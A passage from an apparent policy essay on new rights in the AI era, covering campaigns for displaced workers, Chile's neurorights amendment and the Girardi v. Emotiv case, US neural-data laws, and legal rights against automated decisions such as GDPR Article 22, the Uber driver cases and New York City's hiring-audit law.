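Bob thinks this worry is misplaced. Anyone can announce a right, but gatekeepers take up so few that a limited set of rights still gets most of the money and attention. The Assembly recognised two new rights in twelve years, which supports his view. The inflation argument also implies that recognising a right to water, for example, should have led governments to take the ban on torture less seriously, and an analogy with money is not enough to establish that it did. A more convincing objection is that new rights compete with existing ones for attention, because an organisation with a small staff may have to drop one campaign to start another.

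The main argument for naming a right is that people can later use it in ways its drafters did not foresee. Montana put a right to a "clean and healthful environment" in its state constitution in 1972. Sixteen young people later relied on it to challenge a law that stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions when they reviewed projects. They won in 2023, and the state's supreme court upheld the ruling in 2024.

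A new right is not always necessary, though. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a group of older Swiss women who said their government had done too little about climate change. The court relied on the long-established right to private and family life and did not recognise a separate right to a healthy environment.

Recognition can also help campaigners outside court. Bob notes that it can help a scattered group see itself as a political force and can attract money from foundations. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States felt it had to explain why it still needed landmines in Korea, which it would not have done without a norm against them. It kept the mines, however. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, supported the 2022 resolution but similarly warned that "simply affirming" the right was not enough, according to the American Society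 of International Law (ASIL).

### Who would campaign for displaced workers?

Trade unions are well placed to press for a new right, since they have money, lawyers and experience of bargaining over new technology. But they mainly represent people with jobs, and workers who leave an occupation usually leave its union too. A union may reasonably put more effort into saving its members' jobs than into securing an income for former members. For example, the nurses' union at Montefiore won a right to meet hospital leaders if AI replaced its members, which is of little use to someone who has already left nursing.

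People made redundant could organise themselves, but a former translator and a former invoice clerk may not see themselves as one group. Suffragists similarly had to persuade many women that the vote was in their interests. Some suffragettes went on hunger strike, broke windows and refused to pay taxes. People without wages could still do the first two, but refusing to pay tax would achieve little if they owed almost none. Outsiders can also lead a campaign, as adults did for children's rights, though they may not ask for what the people affected want.

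The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, is a natural sponsor for a new right. Employers and workers vote there alongside governments, and Finnemore and Sikkink observe that this structure strongly influences the norms it promotes. Unions fill the workers' seats, so people without jobs would depend on unions to speak for them. The ILO has looked beyond employees before, recommending in 2012 that countries guarantee basic income security to people of working age who cannot earn enough. Employers' delegates may be less willing to support a duty on companies that replace their staff with AI.

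Human rights organisations would probably find displacement a difficult cause. A company that buys software, the developer that sells it and customers who want lower prices all contribute to the loss of a job, and none of them has broken a recognised rule. The causal chain is much shorter when a government wrongly refuses someone benefits and she can't pay for food or rent. Campaigners would therefore do better to start with that harm than with automation itself. Neurorights campaigners have an easier case to make, because taking data from someone's brain looks like an intrusion on her body.

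A campaign would also need the support of what Finnemore and Sikkink call critical states, those without which a norm can't achieve its purpose. Most countries could ban landmines by giving up their own, whatever the United States did. But if a few American and Chinese companies earned most of the profits from AI, the United States and China would be critical to establishing a right to share in them. A hundred other governments could recognise that right and still have little to distribute.

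Slow recognition is a serious problem. If a campaign started now and moved as slowly as the one for a healthy environment, the International Court of Justice would not give its opinion until 2079. That is 29 years after even the Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AI outperforming strong professionals. But campaigns have become faster. Finnemore and Sikkink found that the norm against violence towards women went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty years, and they suggest that wars and depressions can make governments look for new ideas. Mass unemployment might do the same, but by then many people would already have lost their bargaining power.

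Campaigners can save time in two ways. The first is to derive a claim from existing rights, as the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights did when it found a right to food within other rights in its charter. People displaced by AI could base their claims on the rights to social security and an adequate standard of living, which are already in the ICESCR. The second is to go directly to a national parliament, which can act without the UN's approval. In March 2020, the United States Congress approved payments to most American households within weeks of the pandemic's arrival. Those payments were temporary, and a law passed that quickly is usually as easy to repeal as it was to pass.

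## What have neurorights laws changed in practice?

Neurorights protect brain activity, the data that devices record from it, and mental integrity. They went from academic papers to a national constitution in four years, and a supreme court has ruled on them. They therefore give early evidence of what a new right does after legislators pass it.

Most of the technology is still fairly limited. Consumer headbands and earphones use electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and software turns the signal into scores for states such as stress or concentration. Doctors also implant electrodes in the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, but regulators already control these implants as medical devices. Campaigners worry more about the consumer products, which are much less regulated, and about what better software might infer from old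 recordings.

### From two papers to Chile's constitution

Two papers from 2017 set out most of the ideas. In *Towards New Human Rights in the Age of Neuroscience and Neurotechnology*, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. In *Four Ethical Priorities for Neurotechnologies and AI*, Rafael Yuste, Sara Goering and colleagues asked for safeguards covering privacy, identity, human enhancement and bias. Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, later founded a campaign group, the Neurorights Foundation. Spichak (2025) reports in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* that he became concerned after his team decoded activity in the visual cortex of mice and manipulated it with lasers.

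Guido Girardi, a Chilean senator and doctor, began working with Yuste in 2019. In October 2020, he and four other senators proposed a constitutional amendment based on Yuste's ideas. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) reports that the original plan was to add five rights: to mental privacy, to personal identity, to free will, to fair access to cognitive enhancement, and to protection from biased algorithms. Legislators dropped the list because they found words like "mind" and "thought" too hard to define, then passed what remained almost without dissent. The Senate voted for it 37 to 0 and then 39 to 0, and the Chamber of Deputies approved it in principle by 143 to 0 with one abstention.

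Chile's Law 21.383 of October 2021 added two sentences to the article of the constitution that protects life and physical and psychological integrity. The first requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their lives and integrity. The second requires legislators to regulate how technology is used on people, with special protection for brain activity and information from it.

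This is mostly an instruction to the legislature. It does not specify who may record brain activity, what consent they need or what happens if they break the rules. A companion bill was meant to fill in those details, but it had not become law when Girardi went to court.

### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi bought a headset to test the provision he had helped to write, according to Context's *Hands off my brainwaves*. It was an Insight, a wireless EEG device sold online by the San Francisco company Emotiv, and it reached him in March 2022. According to the judgment of Chile's supreme court (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023), he opened an account on Emotiv's cloud service and accepted its terms, then accepted them again to connect the headset. He chose the free licence, which did not let him export his own recordings. Emotiv stored the recordings on its servers.

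He then brought an action for protection, a procedure that lets people in Chile go straight to an appeals court when someone violates or threatens certain constitutional rights. He argued that hackers might steal his brain data, that others might link it back to him or sell it, and that Emotiv kept data for research after users closed their accounts. He asked the court to make Emotiv delete his data, rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling the Insight in Chile until it had done so.

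Emotiv replied that he had expressly consented and was complaining about hypothetical risks that any online service carries. It said he could have withdrawn his consent at any time but had never asked to, and had not answered the company's emails about it. Emotiv also argued that the data it kept for research was anonymous, and was therefore statistical information outside Chile's data-protection law.

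The Santiago appeals court agreed with Emotiv in May 2023. It found no concrete threat to Girardi's rights and treated the dispute as being largely about what he had agreed to when he bought the headset. But it ordered Emotiv to delete his data within 15 days, because the company had said it was willing to.

On 9 August 2023, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It quoted the new amendment and described it as a direct mandate to protect people. It also cited a 2006 law that requires scientific researchers to get a person's specific consent in advance. The judges held that accepting a product's terms as a customer did not count as consent to research, even if the company later made the data anonymous. They also thought that the authorities should examine such new technology before anyone sold it. The court found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to psychological integrity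 and privacy by selling the Insight without that review. The headset also lacked a customs certificate.

The court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the headset, and told the health and customs authorities to evaluate the device. It did not order Emotiv to rewrite its privacy policy. About a month later, Emotiv told Context that it would delete the data promptly and had halted sales in Chile until it could show that it complied with the law.

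The official review achieved less. In 2024, Chile's public health institute concluded that the Insight was not a medical device, and so fell outside its ordinary powers, because Emotiv marketed it for research and personal use rather than diagnosis or treatment. The institute had told the appeals court much the same before the ruling. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that, as a result, nobody is clearly responsible for overseeing consumer headsets or the scores and profiles that software derives from their recordings.

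The companion bill could settle this. Legislators introduced it in 2020 and the Senate has passed it, but it was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026. A Chamber committee heard presentations on it that month and scheduled a session with experts including Yuste, so Belisario and colleagues were too pessimistic in thinking the bill unlikely to revive. Part of the delay may be justified. Critics say the bill defines neurotechnology so broadly that it could obstruct emergency stroke treatment, and that its ban on using the technology with people who cannot consent could prevent some paralysed patients from communicating.

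In July 2026, the Chamber approved in principle a bill regulating AI, with 128 votes in favour, according to Cooperativa.cl's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). The bill would recognise another new right, to "digital integrity".

### Would ordinary privacy law have done the same?

Chile already had a law for this sort of dispute. A 1999 statute lets people have their personal data deleted in some circumstances, and Girardi could have got his deleted by asking. The constitution has also explicitly protected personal data since 2018. Pino Pino (2025) argues in *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”* that the Emotiv case was really about data protection, and that the Supreme Court mentioned the new amendment without working out what it meant.

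Belisario and colleagues, who deliberately focus on the doubters, argue that a device that reads brain signals is a new threat to an old right, privacy, just as a new weapon threatens the right to life without changing what that right protects. They also see the lawsuit as staged to promote the companion bill. Girardi was a doctor and an experienced politician who chose to buy the headset and accepted the risks.

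Asking for a new right could also weaken existing ones. Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, told Spichak that campaigners who demand new rights imply that the current ones do not cover the problem, which gives companies "a free pass". She would rather test the existing rights in court first. Similarly, if people who lose their jobs to AI campaigned for a new right to an income, a government could reply that the right to social security in the ICESCR must never have covered them.

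Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino give the best reply in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*. Data-protection law generally applies only to information that can identify someone, so a company can escape it by making recordings anonymous. But a recording that identifies nobody today might identify someone later. Hospitals, for example, stored tissue samples for years before anyone could identify the donors from the tissue itself. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues also argue that data-protection laws deal with separate pieces of data and do too little to address what someone can infer by combining them, such as a person's likely future behaviour.

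These are real gaps, though a legislature could close them by amending a privacy statute. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues accept that the judges could have classed brain data as sensitive under existing law, much as European lawyers did with genetic data before the legislation mentioned it.

The critics are right about the deletion of Girardi's data, because the appeals court ordered it without finding that Emotiv had violated any right. It is harder to tell whether the amendment affected the rest of the judgment. The Supreme Court took its rule about consent to research from the 2006 law, and the missing customs certificate gave it another reason to call in the authorities. But the appeals court had the same older laws available and dismissed the claim. The amendment probably encouraged the Supreme Court to treat the case as more than a dispute over a purchase, and that treatment led to the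 official review and, it seems, to the halt in sales.

### Six American states

American legislators were less ambitious. Most added neural data to the sensitive information that an existing privacy law protected, so they did not need to define the mind or create a new constitutional right. Colorado was first, in April 2024, followed by California, Montana, Connecticut, Vermont and Delaware. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four laws. The details below on Vermont come from *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, and those on Delaware come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*.

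| State | In force from | What the law covers | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Signals from the brain or nerves, if someone uses them or intends to use them for identification | Required |
| California | January 2025 | Signals from the brain or nerves, but not inferences from other data | Not generally required, but people can limit some uses and opt out of sales |
| Montana | October 2025 | Signals from the brain or nerves, but not physical effects such as pupil dilation | Required |
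| Connecticut | July 2026 | Signals from the brain and spinal cord only | Required |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Neural data, as well as inferences that reveal any type of sensitive data | Required, and the use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate |
| Vermont | January 2028 | Signals from the brain and spinal cord only | Required, and the use must be reasonably necessary |

Small differences in how a law defines its terms can leave it with little to regulate. Colorado's law covers neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. Victory points out that companies do not typically use it that way, so the law may apply to very few products. Montana's legislators amended a genetic privacy law but did not change which organisations it covers, namely those that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. A headset company that does neither may be exempt,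 possibly by accident.

A broad definition has problems too, because the nervous system takes part in almost everything the body does. Even typing on a keyboard could count as producing neural data. Yet a company could estimate someone's mood from her heart rate, breathing and voice without measuring her brain, and most of these laws would not treat that as neural data. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, would protect any body data that a company uses to infer a person's mental state, however the company obtained it.

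Consent is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Neurorights Foundation examined 30 user agreements from companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers. Spichak reports that in 29 of them, clicking "I agree" gave the company rights that would let it sell the user's data. A law that only required a clearer consent box would change little, since people who want to use a product usually tick the box. Vermont's law is stronger because it also limits what the company can do after the customer agrees. A company that records brain activity for a meditation app would generally have to use the recordings only for that purpose, and it would need separate consent to sell them. Cooley's lawyers are unsure whether the company could use the recordings to train its own AI models, or whether it could get round the limit by listing advertising as one of its purposes from the start.

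### Workers and the right to sue

An employer could use a brain-monitoring headset to detect when a driver is tired, which might save the driver's life, but could also use one to check whether office workers are paying attention, which they might reasonably resent. Most state privacy laws that cover neural data do not protect people as employees or job applicants. California's is the main exception. Delaware's new law protects workers only through its rules on reports that companies share for decisions such as hiring. Its general rule on consent to the use of neural data does not cover them.

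Bills in California and Illinois would go further, according to a survey by Cooley (2026). The California bill would ban employers from using surveillance tools that collect neural data, while the Illinois bill would stop them from requiring neurotechnology or basing employment decisions on its data. Both would let workers sue. Under the Illinois bill, a worker could claim at least $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for a deliberate or reckless one.

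In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. The recommendation is not binding, and workers cannot sue under it, but legislators who want to regulate neurotechnology at work can now cite it.

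None of this would help a worker much after she lost her job. If a benefits office wanted applicants to wear a headset during interviews to check whether they were telling the truth, most of the state laws would not apply, because they regulate businesses and exempt government agencies. Chile's amendment might help her more, because a constitutional right also binds the state.

The states have mostly left enforcement to public officials. Only the attorney general can enforce Vermont's law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*. Until mid-2029, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. Delaware does not let individuals sue under its privacy law either, and California allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches.

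None of the four states with neural data laws in force appears to have taken public enforcement action under them. The oldest provision is little more than two years old, so the lack of enforcement could mean that companies are complying, that few products fall within the definitions or that officials have other priorities. A private right of action would bring more complaints to court, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

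### How the laws meet the six conditions

Vermont passed two laws on brain data within a month in 2026, and the difference between them shows how much a law's effect depends on its drafting. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026) does almost nothing. It recognises six rights, including mental privacy and freedom of thought, and asks an advisory council to report on possible protections by January 2027. Legislators removed the original bill's rules on consent and the provision that would have let individuals sue. As enacted, the law gives these rights to every individual, but it does not say who must uphold them and provides no remedy if they are violated.

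Vermont's privacy law does much better. It applies to companies that handle the sensitive data of at least 3,000 consumers a year, sets out what they must do, and gives the attorney general power to enforce it. It is weakest on the fifth condition, an enforcer with the means to act. Legislators seem to have expected this. Cooley reports that they left open the possibility of a private right of action if the attorney general does not get enough money and staff.

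Chile's amendment has nearly the opposite strengths. Its wording is vague and directed at the legislature, yet Girardi could take a foreign company to court himself. The Supreme Court applied the constitution directly to that company. Lawyers call this horizontal effect, which means that a constitutional right binds private parties as well as the state. Anyone who wants to use a right against an AI company would need something similar.

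The remedy, deleting the recordings, addressed only part of the harm Girardi alleged. He told Context that Emotiv had used his data to train an algorithm without his permission. If it did, deletion would not remove what the algorithm had learned. Chile also still lacks an authority with clear power over consumer headsets, so the next person with a complaint may have to go to court, as he did.

As for the sixth condition, Emotiv had good reasons to obey the order. It wanted to sell in Chile again, and deleting one customer's recordings, which it had offered to do before it lost, barely affected its business. The case is therefore little evidence of how a company would respond to an order that threatened its main business, or to one from a country whose market it did not need.

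### Why these laws passed so easily

Colorado's bill became law 14 weeks after its introduction, and California's took less than eight months. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* gives the votes in the first four states, which total 517 in favour and 19 against. Of those 19, 17 were in Connecticut, where the bill also changed other parts of the privacy law.

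According to the same briefing, this support did not extend to other body sensors. All four states considered and rejected protections for what companies infer from sensors such as those that track heart rate. The foundation thinks this was partly because such data is less sensitive, but also because each type has companies with a commercial interest in opposing the rules. Smartwatches, for example, can reveal a good deal about someone's state of mind, but far more companies make money from them than from EEG headbands. The foundation now advises legislators to leave other body sensors out of neural data bills.

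Neurorights campaigners faced unusually weak opposition because the neurotechnology industry was small, few voters had heard of it, and the laws did not require governments to spend much or companies to give up much revenue. Opposition may strengthen as the industry grows. Campaigners for other rights could also try to act early, since companies are easier to regulate before they have large profits to defend, but the biggest AI companies are already well past that stage.

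A right to an income would be much harder to pass than a neurorights law, because it would mainly require the government to pay people. Paying 1,200 euros a month to a million people who had lost their work to AI would cost 14.4 billion euros a year. The companies and investors taxed to fund it would have strong reasons to fight the law, and far more money to fight it with than the makers of EEG headsets have.

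## What does a right against automated decisions give the person affected?

A right against automated decisions mainly entitles the person affected to an explanation and a review by a human, so it costs much less to honour than a right to an income. Europeans have had such rights for decades. A 1978 French law stopped courts from relying solely on automated processing to assess a person's behaviour, and a 1995 European directive extended the idea to other decisions. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

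### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by software. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions for this right to apply: an organisation has reached a decision about someone, it relied solely on software to do so, and the result has a legal or similarly significant effect on her.

Refusing a social benefit or cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement as examples of similarly significant effects. Most online advertising does not affect people significantly enough to qualify.

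The word "solely" is harder to apply. EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidance that human involvement must be meaningful, not token. Suppose software ranks 400 job applications and a recruiter reads only the top 20. Software alone has rejected the other 380 applicants. The recruiter could confirm those rejections in about an hour by spending ten seconds on each, but that would almost certainly be a token review. A meaningful review requires someone with the authority to overrule the software and enough time and information to notice when it is wrong.

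Even a fully automated decision is lawful in three situations: when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, and when she explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let her bring in a human, give her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

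Anna, the invoice clerk whose benefits agency counted her severance pay as wages, would have a strong case that Article 22 covers the refusal of her claim. A program made the decision within a minute, and it denied her a benefit. But if a statute authorised the agency to automate its decisions, she would have whatever safeguards legislators had put in that statute, and those might be weak.

### How the EU's top court widened it

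SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also said it had made no decision about her, because the bank decided whether to lend.

If the courts had accepted this, nobody would have owed her an explanation, because SCHUFA had not made the refusal and the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies whether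 or not the person affected invokes it.

The ruling makes it harder for two companies to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. The same reasoning could cover firms that score tenants or job applicants. According to the law firm Michalsons, the judges did not settle the woman's own case but sent it back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring anyway.

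The second major ruling arose from a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. According to a CJEU press release, an Austrian operator refused the contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". That decision was final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined because it thought the company had already told her enough.

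In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Anna, for example, could learn that she would have qualified if the program had left out her severance pay, which would be far more useful to her than the source code.

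A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. It prevents a company from refusing to answer just by claiming a trade secret. Rijo reports that three months after the ruling, an Austrian court applied it and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

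Both rulings help people who can wait. The Vienna court sent its questions to Luxembourg in February 2022 and got an answer three years later, after the customer had already won once. Someone who has lost her wages and needs to pay rent cannot wait that long, although later claimants can use the precedent.

### What the Uber and Ola drivers got

The most useful test of Article 22 for workers came from lawsuits by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, supported by the non-profit Worker Info Exchange. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases on 4 April 2023. One involved four drivers, three from Britain and one from Portugal, whose accounts Uber had closed, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The other two were about access to data.

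In the first case, Uber had notified the drivers that it was closing their accounts for fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, says the drivers had no personal contact with Uber and lost a good deal of income. Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated because its staff had reviewed the software's findings. The lower court accepted this argument, but the appeal judges rejected it, finding that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

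The judges also found that several everyday functions of the apps met the test for automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating the probability that a driver was committing fraud. These decisions matter to a driver nearly as much as dismissal because they determine what she earns in a day. A human manager who made them would have to be able to give reasons if a driver asked.

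The drivers had sued for information, and the court mainly ordered Uber to provide it. Uber did not fully comply. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties in the case of two drivers, from Britain and Portugal, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. At that rate, €584,000 is the penalty for 146 days.

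A penalty of €4,000 a day is a lot of money for two drivers, but Uber's revenue in 2024 was about $44 billion, or $120 million a day. A company of that size can treat the penalty as a modest fee for keeping its methods private. The penalty was for withholding information, and it did not pay the drivers for lost work or require Uber to take them back.

A larger sanction followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers, which a French human rights group submitted to France's regulator. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that between 2018 and 2022, software suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings,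 and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that no human reviewed these decisions.

Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls the fine the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. Even if Uber loses, the fine, which amounts to about €4.8 million per complainant, will go to the Dutch state, and drivers who want compensation will have to claim it separately.

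Courts and regulators can punish a company for having no human review, but ensuring that the review works is much harder. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do this job. They accept the software's mistakes and sometimes overrule its correct decisions. Better software could make this worse, because a reviewer who finds one error in a thousand cases will stop looking carefully. The main benefit of a human reviewer may then be that someone is accountable for the decision.

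### A new right to an explanation

Article 22 does not apply when a human makes a real decision with a program's help. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act partly fills that gap. It covers decisions based on the output of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can require the organisation that used the system to explain what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

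A rejected applicant could therefore get an explanation even if a recruiter had thought hard about her application. She could not use Article 86 to demand a new decision, but the explanation might give her the evidence to challenge the rejection under another law, such as a ban on discrimination.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that EU governments gave final approval to a law amending it on 29 June 2026. The amendments postponed the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so formally it began to apply in August 2026. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed chapter. An organisation that received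 a request today could reasonably argue that no system yet counts as high-risk, so December 2027 is the realistic start date.

### How legislators narrow these rights

In November 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of situations in which organisations may make them. It would also loosen the exception for contracts. A bank that wants to automate its loan decisions now has to show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if its staff could do the work. Under the proposal, the exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision.

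The Commission presented this as a clarification, and it has some merit. Most people would rather get a small loan approved in a minute than wait a week for a human, and anyone refused could still ask for a human review afterwards. But many people won't ask. If software wrongly refuses 1,000 people and one in twenty requests a review, 950 wrong refusals stand. Reviewing cases before the decision takes effect protects people who don't know their rights, are ill or have given up.

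EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, found that the first compromise draft between national governments appeared to remove the rewrite. After months of negotiation, the Council of the EU, which represents those governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). If that position also leaves out the rewrite, governments will be defending Article 22 as it stands. The first draft is only weak evidence that it does, because governments changed other parts of the package right up to October.

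The European Parliament seems inclined to keep strong safeguards too. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a joint draft from two of its committees largely preserved the protections on automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee text. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's version, and that Parliament should settle its position in February. Parliament and the Council then have to negotiate a final text, and the current Article 22 remains in force until they do.

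Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Someone who knows about these safeguards and uses them has lost fairly little. But software can now make most decisions first, and the person affected has to ask for a review.

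The act also lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out token reviews, but a less sympathetic government could use it to approve quick checks that a court would have called symbolic. Although Parliament has to approve the regulations, this is a much easier way to weaken a right than passing a new act.

Colorado passed the first broad American law on the use of AI in important decisions, but repealed it before it took effect. The AI Act of 2024 would have required companies that built or used AI for such decisions, in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, to assess the risks in advance and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses objected to the cost and to the vagueness of the duty, and legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026. They repealed it in May 2026, when the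 federal government was also trying to override state AI laws.

Its replacement, which is due to start in January 2027, keeps the parts that help an individual after a bad decision. Companies will have to tell people when they use software to help decide about them. After an unfavourable result, people can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review, though the company only has to provide the review where commercially reasonable. The replacement drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and the compulsory risk assessments. As before, only the attorney general can enforce it.

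Losing the assessments matters because people see only their own cases. An explanation can help someone find out that a program misread her income, but not that it rejects people over fifty twice as often as everyone else. Someone has to look at the results for the whole group to find that out, and the replacement doesn't require anyone to do so.

Jurisdictions are moving in different directions. California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decisions in 2025, and companies must comply from January 2027.

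### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor looks at the whole group, comparing how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it on them.

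Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit results from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent).

The 95 per cent of employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because Local Law 144 applies only if software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, software does this only if its output is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor or overrides human conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than that and publish nothing. Outsiders then cannot tell whether it is exempt or in breach. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of a document has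 no clear meaning. Employers also have a motive to interpret the law narrowly, since an audit that found bias could help a rejected applicant sue.

The city's consumer protection department, which enforces the law, could investigate more than what companies publish on their websites. It examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also found that the department relied heavily on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer has used. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software went to the wrong place.

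Local Law 144 specified who had to comply and set fairly precise obligations. It failed mainly because the enforcer waited for complaints from people who could not see the violation. Even if an employer complied fully, an applicant would have received only a notice and a link to some statistics. The employer did not have to explain or reconsider a rejection.

### When is it cheaper to break the law?

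The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a rational offender compares what he gains from an offence with the punishment he can expect. For a company that cares only about money, this means multiplying the fine by the chance of having to pay it:

expected penalty = chance of paying the fine × size of the fine

The company has a financial reason to obey if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the law.

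New York City found one violation where the auditors found at least 17, so when it examined a company that was breaking the law, it had at most about a 1 in 17 chance of catching it. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, so the expected penalty is roughly $500 ÷ 17, or $29. Assuming a bias audit costs $20,000, ignoring the law is much cheaper than complying.

But the law treats each day of use as a separate violation and allows fines of up to $1,500 for later ones. A year of use could therefore bring fines of up to $500 + 364 × $1,500, or $546,500. One seventeenth of that is about $32,000, which makes the audit cheaper. This assumes that the city examines the company. If it examines one employer in ten, the expected penalty falls to about $3,200, and breaking the law is again cheaper than the audit. The maximum fine was large enough to work, but only if the city inspected most employers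 and charged them for every day.

Uber's €825 million fine is over a million times as large as New York's $500, so it should be a better deterrent. Nobody outside the company knows how much it saved by leaving out human review. If proper review would have cost €10 million a year, Uber saved €50 million from 2018 to 2022. Leaving it out would then have been a bad bargain if the chance of having to pay the fine was more than about 6 per cent (50 ÷ 825).

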